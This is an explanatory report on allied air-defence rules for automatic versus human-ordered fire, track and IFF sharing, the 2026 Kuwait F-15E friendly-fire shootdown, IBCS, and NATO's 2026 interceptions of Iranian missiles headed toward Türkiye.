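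Each country whose people or equipment would carry out an attack has a national officer who can veto it, whom NATO calls a red-card holder. These officers usually review the attack in parallel with the coalition commander. This protects a government's position better than any written rule can, because the officer sees the actual case. The arrangement works for a planned strike on a building, but in air defence it requires an officer on duty around the clock, with the full air picture and legal advice, who can answer in seconds. A more workable version would give the officer a veto over switching a battery to automatic mode, instead of over each shot.

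**Limits written into the software.** Software could block a battery from firing automatically outside a set area, at a forbidden class of target, or before its government has released the setting. The block is instant, and nobody has to remember the setting under pressure, as the tactical director failed to do before the F/A-18 shootdown. However, one coding mistake would affect every battery running the software, and an ally may not be allowed to inspect the code. Governments would also have to decide who may change a limit in wartime, and whether the change needs a new legal review.

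National control of data would make another kind of software limit possible. A country that objects to automatic fire could mark its tracks as unsuitable for it, so that an ally's battery would need a human order before firing on them. Officials haven't said whether the backbone will allow this. Marking tracks this way would give cautious governments a say in how their data is used, but allied crews would see tracks that their weapons could not fire on automatically.

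### The cluster munitions precedent

Allies have already had to work out how to fight together when only some of them accept a ban. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its parties from using these weapons, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and from assisting anyone else in using them. The United States never joined, but at least 21 of its 27 NATO partners had joined when Goddard wrote.

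Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets a party take part in military operations with a state outside the treaty, even if that state might use cluster munitions. The party still may not produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use them itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is within its exclusive control. It must also notify its partners of its obligations and do its best to discourage them from using the weapons.

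A similar clause for automatic fire might allow a country that requires an order for each shot to share tracks with an ally that doesn't, and to fight beside it. The country could not set its own weapons to fire automatically, and its officers could not ask for automatic fire when the choice of mode was theirs alone. It would have to tell its allies about these limits before the operation started.

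Parts of this would work well. Crews would know that they could ask an ally to stop an incoming missile without asking how the ally's battery was set. The duty to notify would help fill in the commanders' matrix. The duty to discourage fits less well, because a government would be urging its allies to stop using a mode that may be protecting that government's own troops.

The phrase "exclusive control" would cause more trouble. If an officer from the cautious country commanded a multinational sector and ordered an ally's battery into automatic mode, the clause would permit the order because the ally's crew and government also have a say in the choice. The officer's government probably didn't intend that. Parties to the convention also disagree about whether Article 21 lifts the ban on assistance during joint operations or only confirms that such operations are lawful. In a network where a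 shared track can directly trigger a launch, the answer would decide whether a cautious country could share its tracks at all.

There is also no treaty ban on automatic air defence that would require an exception. Goddard explains that under the general law of state responsibility, helping another state is wrongful only if the act would be unlawful for both. A government that objects only on policy grounds would not break international law merely by sending a track to a battery in automatic mode. In air defence, then, an Article 21 clause would mainly give crews clear instructions and governments political cover.

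### Three batteries, three permissions

Differing permissions will soon be a practical issue in Lithuania. German air defence units are due to arrive in 2027 with a permanent brigade, while Lithuania adds to its own batteries, according to Fakti.bg's *Germany to Deploy Air Defense Systems in Lithuania in 2027*. The following case is invented, and its batteries don't represent particular countries.

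Three batteries from three countries guard neighbouring sectors, each 30 km across. North may fire automatically at uncrewed targets at any time. Centre needs an order for each shot. South may fire automatically only in armed conflict. In the table, "crisis" means that incursions are under way or an attack seems likely, but South's government has not recognised an armed conflict. "By order" means that an operator with engagement authority orders each shot.

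| Target class | Peacetime | Crisis | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic or cruise missile | North automatic; Centre and South by order | Same as peacetime | North and South automatic; Centre by order |
| Confirmed drone | All by order | North automatic against mass raids; otherwise by order | North and South automatic; Centre by order |
| Hostile crewed aircraft | Only on an order from the air operations centre | Same as peacetime | All by order |
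| Object that may have people aboard | No shot until someone has looked at it | Same as peacetime | By order, after an attempt to identify it |

The right of self-defence still applies in every box. Some joint rules are stricter than a national permission. North gives up automatic fire at drones in peacetime, and in a crisis uses it only against mass raids, because a lone drone leaves minutes to decide and may belong to a friendly country. In war, South gives up automatic fire at crewed aircraft and at anything that may have people aboard, because a mistake could kill an allied crew or civilians.

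The table would need some supporting rules:

- The rules of the country that owns the weapon apply, wherever the sensor is. A firing command from North's radar reaches Centre as a recommendation.
- South's government decides when armed conflict has begun for its battery, and tells the other two at once.
- Two independent sensors must agree before any battery treats a track as uncrewed and fires automatically.
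- Each battery fires automatically only at tracks inside its own sector.
- A battery that loses the data link goes back to firing by order, unless it has a second sensor of its own.

An enemy could exploit the last rule by jamming the link to switch off North's automatic fire. Without the rule, North would rely on one radar, and in 2003 the battery that hit the F/A-18 fired at a false missile track. The drafters would have to decide which risk concerned them more.

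Suppose a cruise missile enters North's sector during a crisis and flies south at 250 metres per second, so it crosses each sector in 120 seconds. For simplicity, every interceptor takes 20 seconds to arrive, each battery can reach all of its own sector, and a battery fires again only after seeing that its previous shot missed.

After 40 seconds, two radars have both classified the track as a cruise missile. North fires automatically. It would have time for four attempts, but the first misses and the cruise missile disappears behind a ridge.

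The missile keeps its label when it crosses into Centre's sector, but the permission to fire automatically does not carry over. Centre's operator takes 30 seconds to check the track and order a shot, and the interceptor arrives 50 seconds after the missile entered the sector. If it misses and the next order takes just as long, the second interceptor arrives at 100 seconds, leaving no time for a third. In automatic mode, Centre could have made six attempts.

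The missile reaches South, whose government is still deciding whether this is an armed conflict. South also needs an order for each shot, so it gets two attempts to intercept the missile. It would have had six if its government had already decided that this was an armed conflict.

The difference is larger in a raid. If ten such missiles cross Centre's sector together and one operator handles them in turn, at 30 seconds each, only three interceptors can arrive before the missiles leave. A single order covering all ten would solve this, and under the Pentagon's directive it would count as a human selecting a discrete group of targets. Centre's government would have to agree beforehand that it also counts as "an order for each shot".

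The same three permissions hardly matter against a slow object in peacetime. A track at 50 metres per second takes ten minutes to cross each sector. It doesn't answer the identification query and might be a light aircraft, so nobody fires. A fighter pilot looks at it after eight minutes and sees a drone, but it is above a town, so North's operator holds fire. Defence24's *East Front News #122* reports a similar case in Poland in November 2026, when a commander authorised forces to shoot down a Russian drone, but they held back because it turned east and a shot could have endangered civilians.

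When the drone reaches Centre's sector, the order takes 30 of the 600 seconds available, about 5%, compared with a quarter of the time available against the cruise missile.

### Would an enemy look for the gaps?

An enemy that knew these rules would send its missiles through Centre's sector. It might learn them fairly cheaply by flying drones across several borders and noting who fired, how soon and at which targets. Romania had recorded 39 drone incursions in 2026 by early December, up from nine in all of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Comandantul trupelor americane din Europa laudă România și o dă ca exemplu*. Many of these probably resulted from Russian attacks on Ukrainian targets near the border, but they still let Russia observe the response.

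Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told Defense News that the most demanding challenge would be Russia "nibbling a bit of any of our countries" and gambling that NATO would not react. He meant troops on the ground, but the same tactic would work well against South. An attacker could keep its strikes small and deniable enough that South's government never recognised an armed conflict, and South's battery would never be allowed to use its automatic mode.

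In this example, mixed rules are better than one rule for all three batteries, at least until Centre's government changes its mind. There are only two ways to get a single rule. If everyone adopts Centre's rule, the whole front becomes as slow as Centre, and the attacker no longer has to look for a gap. If everyone must allow automatic fire, Centre's government may withdraw its battery, which would reduce the number of attempts at a missile from two to none.

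Planners can make the gaps smaller without uniform rules. North's battery could stand close enough to cover part of Centre's sector if Centre's government allowed an ally to fire automatically over its territory. A government may consistently refuse to take responsibility for automatic fire by its own crew and still accept it from an ally, much as parties to the cluster munitions convention work with the United States, which has not joined it. The rule against automatic fire outside a battery's own sector would then need an exception, and the two governments would have to agree in advance on who is responsible for the debris.

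South needs a different fix, because the attacker can influence when the permission takes effect. Its government could decide in advance that a specific event, such as a confirmed cruise missile attack on allied territory, authorises automatic fire against missiles until a minister cancels it. Ministers would lose the chance to consider the first attack before their battery responded automatically, which some would find hard to accept.

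The allies could also keep the table secret. An enemy would then have to test the defences to work out the permissions, but allied pilots would still need to know them, and the public would have little way to judge whether "human responsibility" meant that a person ordered each shot or that an officer watched a screen.

Gaps in detection and interception are worth examining alongside differences in permission. Defence24 reports that investigators have confirmed that all three objects that came down in Poland on 20 November were Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles. It says the finding reinforces doubts about Poland's ability to detect and intercept missiles coming from Ukrainian airspace. Nothing public suggests that a national caveat let the three missiles through.

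## Kuwait and Poland: sharing radar tracks and identities between allied systems

Rules about who may fire are of little use if the network shows an aircraft in the wrong place or with the wrong identity. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters while Iran was attacking Kuwait and the American forces based there. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot probably fired the missiles, although neither government has confirmed this. No public evidence points to an automatic engagement.

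Two months later the United States approved selling Kuwait a command network that connects radars and launchers. Poland already uses this type of network with its Patriot batteries. It could fix some of the problems that cause such mistakes, though perhaps not the one that led to the loss of the three F-15Es.

### Three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, in a campaign Washington calls Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Kuwait and other Gulf countries.

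The main official account of the shootdown is *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. CENTCOM said Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" the jets at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March, just after 7 a.m. in Kuwait, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said all six crew members ejected safely, Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and the cause was under investigation.

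Kuwait has said less. Its defence ministry announced that several US military aircraft had crashed, that the crews had survived and that it was working with US forces on the circumstances, according to Emirates 24/7's *Several US military aircraft crash in Kuwait; all crew survive* (2026). *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) pointed out that neither side named the unit that fired or the place. "Air defences" can mean fighters as well as missile batteries, so the official wording leaves the type of weapon unclear.

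The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired on the American jets, citing three people familiar with early reports. One of them, a US official, said a single pilot had launched three missiles (Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) quotes the passage). *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also cites people familiar with the matter, who said investigators no longer favoured the theory that the jets were hit by ground fire. The two reports may rely on the same few people or the same early findings. Janes, a defence publisher, later described the claim that one F/A-18 shot down all three jets as uncorroborated.

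The physical evidence fits the F/A-18 account fairly well. A video that emerged on 6 March appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). TWZ thought the footage genuine but could not confirm it. In an earlier video, an F-15E flies straight and level until it explodes, as if its crew had no warning. This suggests a heat-seeking missile, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), because the F-15E can detect the radar signals that guide some missiles but has no sensor that warns of a heat-seeker. The explosion also looked small, which fits the F/A-18's heat-seeking Sidewinder. Its 9.4 kg warhead is about half the weight of the next smallest candidate's.

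In the competing account, a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called this the general consensus but offered no evidence for it. Patriot missiles rely on radar guidance, so the F-15E crews would probably have had some warning. A Norwegian blog suggests a short-range battery with heat-seeking missiles instead (Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges*). That would explain the lack of warning and the small explosion, but not the fighter in the video.

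If the F/A-18 account is correct, a human chose to fire. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that the aircraft's computer can point a Sidewinder at a radar track and display a cue to shoot, but the missile launches only when the pilot presses the trigger. It then homes on the target by itself, as guided missiles have done for decades. If a Patriot fired instead, nobody has said which mode it was in. New Lines Magazine and Norsk Luftvern use the incident to warn about AI or automation, but neither shows that software decided to fire at the F-15Es.

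### Why didn't the pilot recognise them?

Nobody has published an answer. Under the procedure, a pilot who detects an unknown aircraft first sends an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, flies close enough to look. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even if the F-15Es had switched off their transponders, firing on them would not have been justified unless they had also shown hostile intent.

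TWZ's former F/A-18 pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. The explanation he found least implausible was that a ground controller had identified the F-15Es as hostile and directed the Kuwaiti pilot to them, and that the pilot "has seen what he wanted to see". In that case the error would have started on the ground, where shared tracks matter most, and the pilot would have failed to catch it.

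Pilots can misidentify an aircraft even when they can see it. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, after making a visual check. A US radar aircraft had been in contact with the helicopters and had their correct identity, but its crew didn't pass it to the fighter pilots.

Kuwaiti officials were reportedly on edge as well. About 21 hours before the shootdown, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba. US radar never detected it and no alarm sounded, according to an Army review that the Associated Press obtained (The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026)). A force that has just missed a real threat may be quicker to accept the next apparent threat as real. According to Janes, Iranian F-5 pilots claimed to have bombed a base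 in northern Kuwait and said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the F-15Es. Iran has an interest in promoting that account, though CENTCOM did mention Iranian aircraft among the attackers.

It is also unclear how much Kuwait knew about the American flights. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), CENTCOM said it had built a regional network of partner air defences before the war. An opinion article in Defense Daily, *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, argues that the partners' systems worked in parallel, each with its own picture of the airspace. Both could be right, since a network may pass on missile warnings quickly without giving every partner a reliable track of every friendly aircraft.

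More than seven months after the loss, no public finding had explained it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly fire losses and gives no cause. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reached the same conclusion in September. The findings on the F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down in 2003 took far longer to appear, so this delay isn't unusual.

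### What allies send each other

Allies share three kinds of information that are easy to confuse: tracks, the codes that let aircraft identify themselves, and data precise enough to guide a missile.

Tracks mostly travel over Link 16, an encrypted, jam-resistant radio network that many allied fighters, warships and missile batteries use. It divides each second into 128 time slots, and each participant transmits in the slots that network planners have assigned to it. An aircraft on the network regularly reports its own position and identity, which is very good evidence that it is friendly. Units also report tracks of objects their radars have detected, giving each one a track number, position, course, speed, identity and a score for the position's accuracy. Normally only the unit with the best data on an object reports it, so that five radars don't produce five tracks of one aircraft. Units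 typically update an air track about once every 12 seconds, which is the length of the network's slot cycle.

IFF is a separate exchange between an aircraft and the unit querying it. Allies share the secret code material beforehand, and it changes at set times. For a friendly reply to reach the right display, the aircraft needs a working transponder loaded with current codes, the querying unit needs matching codes, and that unit's computer must attach the reply to the correct track. A fault in any of these can make a friendly aircraft look unknown. The Aviationist lists wrong codes and a malfunction among the possible causes in Kuwait.

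Fire-control data has to be more accurate than an ordinary surveillance track and arrive much more often. A headquarters that only needs to know something is coming can use a track that is a kilometre out, but an interceptor has to get close enough to hit the target. A battery can use an ally's data in three ways, each relying on it more heavily than the last.

| Method | What the ally's data does | What the battery's own radar does |
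|---|---|---|
| Cueing | Shows the battery where to look | Finds and tracks the target before launch, then supports the whole engagement |
| Launch on remote | Lets the battery launch before its own radar has the target | Picks up the target after launch and takes over the guidance |
| Engage on remote | Supports both the launch and the guidance | Need not see the target at all |

Bad data used for cueing wastes time because the battery's radar searches the wrong patch of sky. In a launch on remote, bad data can also waste an interceptor, although the battery's own radar may still detect the problem. In an engage-on-remote shot, the crew may have no sensor of their own to check the ally's track.

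These terms describe where the data comes from, not whether a human ordered the shot. An engagement on remote data can be semi-automatic, or a supervised weapon can carry it out by itself.

### Two seconds late, ten seconds late

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is 500 metres from its reported position after 2 seconds and 2.5 km after 10. Good software estimates the current position by projecting the track forward, which works well as long as the aircraft flies straight. The table also shows the error when the aircraft begins a steady turn of about 3 g (an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared) at the moment of the report.

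| Age of the report | Error if the display shows the old position | Error if the software assumes a straight path and the aircraft turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 500 m | 60 m |
| 10 seconds | 2.5 km | 1.4 km |
| 12 seconds, one Link 16 cycle | 3 km | 2.0 km |

Suppose an interceptor switches on its seeker 10 km from the target's predicted position, and the seeker covers 5 degrees to either side. At that distance it covers 10 km × tan 5°, or about 875 metres, each way. It will find the target if the track data is 2 seconds old, but if the data is 10 seconds old, it may miss a target that has turned. Worse, it may find something else nearby, as the Patriot interceptor did near Karbala in 2003.

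A misaligned radar also causes errors, even when its reports are fresh. If its north reference is off by one degree, an object 100 km away appears about 1.7 km from its true position.

Old or misplaced reports also cause errors in the software that matches reports to aircraft. Suppose it treats two reports as one aircraft if their positions are within 1 km and their speeds and courses match. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that it doesn't adjust old positions for the aircraft's movement since the report.

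A delayed radar report can make one aircraft appear as two. Radar A reports an F-15E immediately, while radar B's report of the same jet arrives late. At 250 metres per second, a delay of more than 4 seconds puts the two reported positions more than 1 km apart, and the software creates a second track. The IFF reply stays with the first track, so the second appears as an unknown aircraft flying close behind a friendly one.

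Now an unidentified jet follows the F-15E, 2.5 km behind it. Radar A sees only the follower, and radar B reports the F-15E 10 seconds late. The delay puts the F-15E 2.5 km behind its true position, exactly where the follower is now, so the software merges the two aircraft into one track. At this spacing, any delay between about 6 and 14 seconds would cause the same mistake.

A smaller matching distance reduces false mergers but creates more duplicates, and a larger one does the reverse. Real software uses better tests and projects tracks forward, but there is still a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. It gets harder to manage when many aircraft fly close together or turn sharply.

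### How a wrong identity spreads

Suppose a controller had already labelled the follower in the merged track hostile. The network now shows one hostile track for two aircraft. Radar A then picks up the F-15E 2.5 km ahead of that track, on the same course and at the same speed. The software may treat this as a correction to the track's position and move the track forward, along with its label. The F-15E would then be labelled hostile, and the follower would reappear as a new, unknown track.

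That label goes out on the link and is displayed by a battery in another country, a ship and an air operations centre. An officer who phones around to check may hear from three headquarters that the track is hostile, although all three are repeating one computer's mistake. Even on weapons tight, the label alone can be enough for the battery to fire.

Something similar happened before the US Navy F/A-18 was lost in 2003. Norsk Luftvern recounts that a second Patriot battery reported the same false missile as the first, which made the command post more confident. It calls the second battery's assessment independent. But if interference between the batteries' radars created the false track, as Hawley believes, the two reports had a common cause, and the second was much weaker confirmation than it seemed. The two-sensor rule in the invented case of the three batteries would need to define "independent"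 so that it excludes reports with a common cause.

An IFF reply can also be attributed to the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its captain decided the aircraft was attacking. The ship had received the airliner's civilian reply and a military one, which Norsk Luftvern says almost certainly came from a fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had left. A nearby warship, USS Sides, had identified the airliner correctly, but its captain assumed that Vincennes had better information and said nothing.

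Wrongly labelling an aircraft friendly is also dangerous. According to the same blog, a US radar aircraft had labelled an Iraqi jet friendly in 1987 before the jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. An air force that reacts to what happened in Kuwait by marking doubtful aircraft as friendly would make the opposite mistake.

An identity can get lost even aboard a single ship. Failed equipment and rushed training contributed to USS Gettysburg shooting down a US Navy Super Hornet in December 2024, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. Norsk Luftvern adds that the cruiser had had IFF faults for days, including replies that did not match the tracks on its data link. Those on watch didn't know the IFF system had failed, and the two returning jets appeared as unknown. The ship's captain ordered the shot.

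A second observation from a different kind of sensor helps more than another copy of the same track. So does sending the reason for a label along with the label, because the crew has more reason to doubt "hostile, by procedure" than "hostile, seen by a pilot". If the display also shows the age of the last IFF reply, the crew can see when a "friendly" label is based on an old reply. This information takes little radio capacity, but it takes up space on a crowded screen.

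### What IBCS changes

The launchers in a Patriot battery traditionally depend on the battery's own radar. If that radar fails, or a hill hides the target from it, the launchers can do little. Link 16 shows the crew what other units detect, but an ordinary Link 16 track is usually good only for cueing.

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which Northrop Grumman developed, replaces the closed set with a network, using kits to connect each radar and launcher. At a command post, software combines the measurements from all the connected radars into one track, and an operator can assign any connected launcher within reach. The software receives the underlying measurements and their times, so it can work out where the aircraft was at each moment instead of choosing between two finished tracks of different ages. Accurate, frequent measurements also make it possible to engage on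 remote.

Early test results were mixed. A 2016 trial with soldiers went badly because the software was unstable, and the Army delayed the programme. In August 2020 soldiers using IBCS at White Sands, New Mexico, intercepted all four targets in two live firings, the first against two cruise missile surrogates and the second against a ballistic missile and a cruise missile. The July 2021 test is the most relevant to coalitions. Northrop Grumman said that IBCS combined data from six sensors: two F-35 fighters, two Army Sentinel radars, one Patriot radar and one Marine Corps radar. One of the two cruise missile surrogates in that test was jamming, and a Patriot interceptor hit the other.

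These intercept tests show that the network can guide an interceptor using several services' radars, but there were too few to give a reliable success rate. Because they count hits on real targets, they provide little evidence of how often the system would mislabel a friendly aircraft among hundreds in the air, which was the Defense Science Board's concern about Patriot after 2003.

Poland ordered IBCS in 2018 with its first two Patriot batteries (16 launchers) and plans to have eight batteries. It also intends to connect its shorter-range missiles to the same network, so that a radar bought for one system can support another. Because the sensors and launchers are Polish, Poland does not need another government's permission each time data moves. An allied Patriot battery that reinforces Poland without IBCS would still exchange ordinary tracks over Link 16, but even beside a Polish battery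 it could have a much less precise view of what the Polish radars detect.

A better network also can't share what no sensor has detected. That was the problem at Shuaiba, and it may have been part of the problem on Poland's eastern border in November.

### The sale to Kuwait

On 4 May 2026, the US State Department approved an emergency sale of IBCS to Kuwait for an estimated $2.5 billion. By declaring an emergency, the secretary of state skipped the usual review by Congress. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) lists eight command posts, 14 kits for fitting the system to existing fire units, 35 kits for connecting launchers to the network, and 24 devices that encrypt IFF signals. Kuwait will use IBCS with a new Patriot radar that covers all directions. The State Department had approved the sale of up to eight of these radars in March, for an estimated $8 billion.

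Approval allows a sale to go ahead. It doesn't mean that Kuwait has the equipment or trained crews.

The sale would do more to prevent a similar shootdown if a Patriot battery was responsible than if an F/A-18 was. If a battery fired because it lacked a good track or a current IFF code, a network with more radars and new encryption devices could help. If a fighter pilot fired at close range, the launcher kits would have made no difference. IBCS might help indirectly if Kuwait feeds the system's air picture to the controllers who direct its fighters, but the published list doesn't show whether it will. The encryption devices may be the most important item on the list, provided that the right units get them and load the same codes as the Americans.

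### The agreements behind the data

An ally whose equipment can receive a track may still not be allowed to have it. In the United States, officials decide under the National Disclosure Policy what classified military information each foreign government may see. Radar data can be sensitive even when the object it shows is not, because a stream of precise positions reveals the radar's range and how well it resists jamming. A government might therefore give an ally a rougher or slower version of a track, which is adequate for warning but not for guiding a missile.

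Under a typical security agreement, the receiving government promises to protect shared information about as well as the sender does, use it only for the agreed purpose and keep it from third countries unless the sender agrees. NATO members accept similar duties under a 1997 agreement on the security of information. Under the Arms Export Control Act, buyers of American arms must also promise not to pass them on without US consent.

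Codes are controlled even more tightly. An encrypted radio or IFF device works only with keys that expire, and the supplier can stop issuing them. An ally's ability to recognise friendly aircraft therefore depends partly on another government's continuing consent. The emergency declaration for Kuwait dealt with congressional review and wouldn't by itself settle which keys and data Kuwait receives.

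Limits on sharing data with third countries are hard to apply in a network that broadcasts tracks to all its members. Suppose Kuwait receives American tracks and wants to warn a neighbour about an aircraft heading its way. If the agreement requires US consent, Kuwait could get it beforehand for whole classes of data, such as the position of any incoming missile. Otherwise it might have to filter the tracks through a gateway, a computer that passes on only what the rules allow. If the rules also require a person to check the tracks, and that takes 10 seconds, the position the neighbour receives may be 2.5 km out.

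Agreements of this kind deal mainly with secrecy. No published one appears to warrant that an ally's air tracks are correct or expressly disclaim their accuracy, though governments keep most detailed arrangements for shared air defence networks secret. Rules in two related areas suggest that a published clause would protect the country supplying the tracks. The standard terms of US government arms sales disclaim any general warranty of the items sold, and a US statute on sharing data about satellites and debris protects the United States from lawsuits over the information it provides. Neither covers a track sent over Link 16 to an allied battery.

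A warranty would be hard to write because the sender doesn't know whether the receiver will use a track to point a radar or to launch a missile, and a government that had to answer in court for every bad position would probably send fewer tracks. But without any promise, the receiving crew in practice has to judge the data, often in seconds. General international law governs who is legally responsible if they judge wrongly. A more modest agreement could oblige each side to state how old and how accurate its data is, say how it reached an identity, and correct mistakes at once. Link 16 already carries an accuracy score for position but has no equivalent for the hostile label.

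## Iranian missiles fired toward Türkiye in 2026: one country's radar, another's interceptor

In March 2026, NATO forces shot down four ballistic missiles heading from Iran toward Türkiye. Unnamed American officials credited US Navy destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean with at least three. No government has said whether an officer ordered each launch or the ships fired automatically under supervision, though NATO's description sounds more like ordered launches.

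### Four missiles in one month

The Turkish defence ministry said the first missile crossed Iraq and Syria on 4 March, and that NATO defences in the eastern Mediterranean destroyed it before it reached Turkish territory. A piece of the interceptor landed in the Dörtyol district of Hatay province and hurt nobody, according to the ministry's statement in Business Today's *Turkey says NATO defences intercept Iranian ballistic missile headed for its airspace* (2026). Militarnyi's *American SM-3 Shot Down Iranian Ballistic Missile Flying Toward Turkey* identifies the piece as a motor from an SM-3, an American ship-launched interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles by hitting them above the atmosphere.

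| Date | Who fired, according to unnamed US officials | Where debris fell |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A US destroyer | Dörtyol, Hatay province |
| 9 March | A US destroyer | Empty fields in Gaziantep province, possibly also Diyarbakır |
| 13 March | USS Oscar Austin | Burning fragments seen over Adana |
| 30 March | Not named | Not stated |

The Gaziantep location comes from the ministry's statement in European Pravda's *NATO shoots down Iranian ballistic missile in Turkish airspace* (2026). A photo caption in The Express Tribune (2026) describes soldiers searching a field in Diyarbakır after the same interception. Report News Agency's *NATO air defense downs third Iranian missile over Türkiye* (2026) relays the sighting over Adana. The ministry announced the fourth interception in words similar to those it used for the earlier ones, according to Report News Agency's *NATO intercepts ballistic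 munition launched from Iran entering Turkish airspace* (2026).

The evidence about who fired the interceptors is thinner. A defence official told Business Insider that the Oscar Austin had launched at least one SM-3 on 13 March, and that destroyers had used the same type of interceptor twice before to protect Turkish airspace (*US Navy destroyers are firing top interceptors to bring down Iranian missiles*, 2026). After the first two shots, NATO had not confirmed which platform fired, according to Turkish Minute's *NATO says it intercepted last week's Iran-fired missile headed for Turkey*. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told reporters on 4 March that he would have to get back to them on what the intercept "looked like" (The Daily Beast).

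The missiles' intended targets are also unclear. An unnamed Turkish official told AFP that the first missile was aimed at a base in Cyprus and veered off course, according to TurDef's *SM-3 Likely Hit the Iranian Ballistic Missile Over Turkiye*. A US military source said the target was İncirlik, the airbase in southern Türkiye where American troops serve (Turkish Minute (2026)). Daily Sabah's *NATO allies boost missile defense posture after Türkiye incident* reported that Iran's armed forces denied firing at Türkiye at all. General Grynkewich, SACEUR and head of US forces in Europe, told American senators that Iran had launched the missiles toward Türkiye (DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026)).

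NATO and the United States have also withheld the altitude and location of each interception, the number of interceptors fired, the sensor that supplied the firing data and the name of the officer who gave permission to fire.

### How NATO divides the work

Ballistic missile defence and air policing are NATO's two standing air defence activities in peacetime. According to the Turkish defence ministry's summary, reprinted in ABNA-SE's *NATO's ballistic missile defense system 'entirely defensive in nature'*, missile defence consists of sensors, command systems and interceptors. Different allies host or supply each part.

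| Part | Where | Who runs it | Reported role in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Kürecik, eastern Türkiye | US troops, for NATO | None confirmed |
| Command centre | Ramstein, Germany | NATO, beside a separate US system | Raised the alert level |
| Aegis destroyers | Rota, Spain | US Navy | Fired at least three times |
| Aegis Ashore sites | Deveselu, Romania, and Redzikowo, Poland | United States, for NATO | None reported |
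| Patriot and SAMP/T batteries | İncirlik, Malatya, Konya | Allies that lend them | A Spanish crew detected the first missile |

The American radar at Kürecik is well placed to detect launches from Iran early, and it came under NATO command in mid-2012 (NATO, 2012). The Aegis Ashore sites have much the same radar, computers and interceptors as a destroyer. The Atlantic Council reported at the time that the United States had handed command of the Romanian site to NATO, which runs it from Ramstein.

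Patriot and the Franco-Italian SAMP/T protect a smaller area than SM-3 and hit missiles near the end of their flight, so they serve as a second chance if an SM-3 misses. The Turkish ministry assigns the Patriot sent to Malatya in March to Allied Air Command at Ramstein (Binnie, 2026). Italy's SAMP/T was due to go to Konya after a June announcement. Spain has kept a Patriot at İncirlik since 2015, and its defence minister confirmed that the crew there detected and reported the first missile (The Washington Times, 2026).

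The Spanish crew's report describes the only publicly confirmed case in March of one ally's sensor contributing to another ally's interception. Kürecik probably tracked the missiles as well, since that is its purpose, but none of the official statements name it. It is also unclear whether a ship used another unit's data only to know where to look, or to launch and guide its interceptor, which is called engage on remote.

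It is less clear which chain of command the ships were under. NATO (2016) describes the destroyers as national contributions and integral parts of the alliance's missile defence, and NATO's *Ballistic missile defence* adds that they serve the NATO mission "when required". Ramstein houses both a NATO and an American missile defence command system, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Since Grynkewich heads both chains of command, he could have approved a shot in either role. Turkish and NATO officials credited the alliance, but they did not disclose whether or when the United States had formally placed the ships under NATO command.

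### Why ten minutes requires an agreement in advance

Colonel Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for NATO's military headquarters, said alliance personnel had identified the first missile, confirmed its path, alerted defences on land and at sea and launched an interceptor in less than ten minutes. *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026) contains his full statement. O'Donnell later told a Turkish journalist that the missile was also destroyed within those ten minutes.

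Ten minutes is roughly the whole flight. One Iranian missile specialist suggested the Damghan base as the launch site, about 1,600 km from Dörtyol. For a missile launched at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the motor burns, the flight time is

T = √(2R/g)

where R is the range and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,600 km, T is about 570 seconds, or nine and a half minutes.

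Only part of that time is available for a decision. Suppose it takes 90 seconds to detect the launch and predict where the missile will land, the interceptor needs 150 seconds to arrive, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least 120 seconds before impact to leave time for a Patriot to try if the SM-3 misses. That leaves 210 seconds to confirm the threat, choose a ship and give permission. These figures are rough guesses, but even twice as long would be too short for 32 governments to meet.

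When NATO's ambassadors met the next day, Allied Air Command's commander had already raised the missile defence alert level across the alliance, and Grynkewich had agreed to keep it raised while Iran's attacks continued. The ambassadors supported the measure unanimously. Their governments had to settle beforehand who could order a shot, which ship or battery would shoot first, and which predicted impact areas counted as threats.

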